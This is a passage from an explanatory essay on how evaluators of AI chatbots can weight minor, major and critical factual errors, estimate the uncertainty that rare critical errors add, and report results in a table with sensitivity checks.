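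With three severity levels, the simplest method is usually to recalculate the ranking over a grid of weights. *MedEvoEval* (2026), which tests AI doctors on simulated cases, does this with its weights for diagnosis, evidence and treatment plan. Four models kept the same order in 60 of 66 settings, and in 35 of the 36 settings that gave all three parts some weight. An evaluator scoring factual errors could vary the major weight from 1 to 10 and the critical weight from there up to 100, then publish the share of the grid in which each model ranks first.

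Weights affect rankings more in some tests than in others. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which grades AI agents on investment banking work, gives each criterion a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10 and found its ranking fairly stable under other weights. *BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for a ranking based on six benchmarks, and the top model changed in 38% of them, compared with 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. Random weights are a harsher test than severity scores need, because critical errors should always count at least as much as minor ones.

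Evaluators can usually rule out more than that. On all five scales in section four, each step up in severity adds at least as many points as the step before. If evaluators assume this, a major error must add at least 2 points when a minor error adds 1. Perplexity then ranks ahead of Copilot, since the two tie when a major error adds 1.2 points. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses a related condition, *second-order dominance*, on the grounds that ordinary dominance doesn't capture the risk of a model's worst outputs.

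### One answer, 25 points

Suppose a model answers 300 questions and makes 30 minor and 6 major errors. If minor errors count for 1 point, major errors for 5 and critical errors for 25, it has 60 penalty points. One critical error would raise the total to 85, a 42% increase, and a second would raise it to 110. If the model averages one critical error per 300 answers and these errors occur at random, about 37% of 300-answer samples will contain no critical errors, 37% will contain one and 26% will contain more. The same model could therefore score 60, 85, or at least 110 by chance.

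The size of this effect follows from a short formula. If errors at each level occur independently, the variance of the total is approximately

w₁²n₁ + w₂²n₂ + w₃²n₃

The variance of the weighted score depends on the squared weights, so rare, severe errors account for a larger share of the variance than of the score. With one critical error, the sample's variance is 30 + 150 + 625 = 805, so its total of 85 typically varies by about 28 points, or 33%. The critical error contributes 29% of the points and 78% of the variance. The plain count of 37 errors varies by about 16%, so the evaluator would need about four times as many answers to measure the weighted score as precisely.

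Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so evaluators who estimate this noise by resampling should redraw whole answers instead of single errors. Freitag and colleagues found that comparisons became more accurate when raters judged the same sentences from every system, and more accurate still when the same person judged them all. With a budget of 900 ratings, taking three consecutive sentences from each of many documents worked better than taking longer passages from fewer documents. For chatbots, this suggests giving every model the same questions and spreading them over many topics.

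### No critical errors in 300 answers

People tend to overestimate how much a sample with no critical errors rules out. If a model made a critical error in 1% of its answers, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, if an event doesn't occur in n cases, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. An evaluator would need about 30,000 answers without a critical error to show that such errors occur in fewer than one answer in 10,000.

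The 30 minor and 6 major errors above add 0.20 points per answer to the weighted penalty. A critical error in 1% of answers would add another 0.25, so critical errors that didn't appear in the sample could more than double the penalty.

The rule also assumes that evaluators would notice any critical error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug studies, advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting that there were none. The best model grader in section seven caught 51% of wrong statements. If it caught the same share of critical ones, finding none in 300 answers would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 2%. For omissions, of which it flagged only 8%, the limit would be about 12%.

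Ordinary error bars hide this uncertainty because the usual standard error for a rate p in n answers, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when p is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are too narrow in small samples even when some errors occur. In their simulations with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson intervals, which still have width when no errors are observed. For no critical errors in 300 answers, a 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 1.3%.

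Resampling doesn't help either. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that a bootstrap interval, which is built by resampling, can also shrink to exactly zero when a rare event is absent. Resampling can't draw a critical error that isn't in the sample. Medical statisticians have long reported an upper limit on the rate of complications that haven't happened yet, a practice that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces through several fields. AI developers could do the same for critical errors.

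### What to publish

An evaluator can fit most of this into one table. The figures below are invented, for two models that answered the same 1,000 questions.

| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the 1,000 answers | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Distorted facts (minor / major / critical) | 40 / 10 / 1 | 30 / 12 / 2 |
| Unsupported claims | 25 / 6 / 0 | 10 / 8 / 1 |
| Omissions | 15 / 4 / 1 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
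| All errors | 80 / 20 / 2 | 50 / 28 / 5 |
| Answers with a critical error (95% interval) | 0.2% (0.05–0.7%) | 0.5% (0.2–1.2%) |
| Penalty points per 100 answers | 23.0 | 31.5 |

Below the table, the evaluator should state:

- **Unit and threshold:** The penalty is per 100 answers and includes every error from minor upwards.
- **Weights and their grounds:** The weights are 1, 5 and 25, which are MQM's defaults and not estimates of harm.
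- **Range of weights:** Model F leads whenever a major error costs more than 2.7 times as much as a minor one, provided that a critical error costs at least as much as a major one.
- **Uncertainty:** Model F's lead is 8.5 points per 100 answers, give or take about 15.
- **Grading:** People or a model graded the errors, and a second grader agreed with a stated share of the severity grades.

Critical errors have their own row so that a reader who cares only about danger can see them separately from the total. Readers can also apply their own weights to the counts. *ERRORQUAKE* calls for reporting the distribution of severity alongside accuracy, and the counts do this without requiring a slope to be fitted.

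In this example, Model F wins under all the usual scales, but its lead could easily be due to chance. Trying a wide range of weights shows only that the ranking in this sample holds across those weights. The evaluator needs to score more answers before calling Model F the better model.

### The case for a single number

Many users have good reasons to want one number instead. A hospital has to choose one model, and a developer comparing fifty versions of a model can't study fifty tables. The calibrated score from Lommel and colleagues meets the same need in translation.

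A table also gives people more results to choose from. Model F's developer could advertise the fewest critical errors and Model G's the fewest errors overall, and both claims would be true. Journalists will pick a headline rate if the evaluator doesn't, as Reuters did with the EBU's 45%. A single score with weights fixed before testing leaves less room for selective reporting.

These are strong arguments for publishing a single number, but they don't justify withholding the counts behind it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) recommends publishing an overall score together with detailed results and sensitivity tests. In its own results, a model called Terra had a small lead over one called Luna on measures of positive impact, but leaving out either of two component benchmarks reversed their order. Terra's lead on measures of negative impact remained when any one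 benchmark was removed. The overall scores alone would not have shown that the second lead was more robust.

Fixing the weights in advance stops evaluators from choosing them to favour a particular model, but the weights may still be wrong. If two models tie when major errors have a weight of 4, and nobody knows whether the right weight is 3 or 5, the evaluator should report that the comparison is unresolved, even if the official score puts one model ahead.
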